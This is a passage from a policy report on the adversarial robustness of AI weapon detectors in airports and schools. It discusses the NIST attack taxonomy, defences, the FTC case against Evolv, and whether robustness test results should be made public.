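NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers much the same attacks as Article 15 in far more detail. Companies that promise protection against "adversarial attacks" may mean very different things, so a buyer can use the taxonomy's terms to ask whether the tests were white-box, whether the attacker could query the detector, and whether the tests covered attacks on the training data.

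The taxonomy also discusses defences and their limits. Against evasion, the main ones are adversarial training, randomised smoothing (taking the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image) and mathematical proofs like those used in certified defences. Against poisoning, it covers cleaning the training data, training methods that tolerate some bad examples, and inspecting the finished model for triggers. But it is a reference document with no pass mark. NIST doesn't certify products against it, and suppliers can ignore it unless a contract requires them to follow it. A school district could write parts of it into a contract without waiting for a new law.

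Consumer protection law instead requires a product to match its advertising. In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv Technologies over its claims for Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner used in schools, stadiums and hospitals. The scanner uses electromagnetic sensors and software instead of camera images, but it is also used to detect weapons. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised the scanner as detecting all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. According to the complaint, a scanner failed in October 2022 to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing at school. The FTC said that staff raised the scanner's sensitivity after the stabbing, and that half of its alarms were then false.

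Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement included no fine, but it forbids the company to misrepresent how well its products detect weapons or ignore harmless items, and it gave certain school customers the chance to cancel their contracts. Evolv said that the case concerned past marketing language and that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. The first point is a fair description of the case, but the second is a weaker defence, because the FTC doesn't have to decide whether a product is effective overall to bring a deceptive advertising case, and the allegations included a missed knife.

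The Evolv settlement does not cover resistance to manipulation, because nobody in the case was accused of trying to fool the scanner's software. The same law could apply to a company that advertised its gun detector as impossible to fool without testing that claim. But a supplier that never mentions adversarial attacks can comply with that law without doing anything about them.

### Should robustness results be public?

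Published weaknesses can help an attacker choose a target. Suppose three approved baggage systems miss a deliberately disguised knife in 5, 10 and 40 per cent of attempts. A smuggler who picks a system at random succeeds 18 per cent of the time on average. If the figures are public, the smuggler can pick the weakest system and succeed 40 per cent of the time. That system might stay in service for months, because airports can't replace scanners quickly and the supplier's corrected software would have to be retested. Results for particular items would help an attacker even more.

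Secrecy also has disadvantages. If buyers don't know that a system misses 40 per cent, its supplier has less reason to improve it and airports may go on buying it. Outside researchers also can't check whether the official test was demanding enough. Attackers may learn about the weakness anyway, since methods for finding such failures are already public.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping test details confidential in European aviation, because national authorities receive the reports and can refuse approval. But the argument holds only if the tests include deliberate attacks, which nobody outside the system can confirm. ECAC could remove that doubt without publishing a weakness by saying which broad kinds of attack it tests and how much its testers know about the model. TrojAI's organisers published their methods and overall scores but kept their test models secret.

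The same compromise is possible for training data. The EU Global Threats programme suggests a shared European library of scans for training and testing. Bordoloi (2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has released 250 artificial X-ray images so that developers can work without sensitive operational data. That is a small number, since suppliers told CASRA they need hundreds or thousands of images for each type of prohibited item. A public library should not include the scans used for official tests, because suppliers could then train on them.

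A useful published result would include the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If testers try 300 independent attacks of one kind and none succeeds, the true success rate for that kind of attack is probably below 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). That figure doesn't apply to other kinds of attack.

The argument for confidentiality is much weaker for schools. A school district has no equivalent of ECAC to examine a gun detector for it, so a result withheld from the district may reach nobody who could reject the product. The district can ask the supplier for an independent test report, under a confidentiality agreement, that covers how often the detector misses guns with and without deliberate interference. The district could then tell parents and taxpayers that the test took place, who carried it out and whether the product met the agreed limit, without revealing which attack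 worked best.
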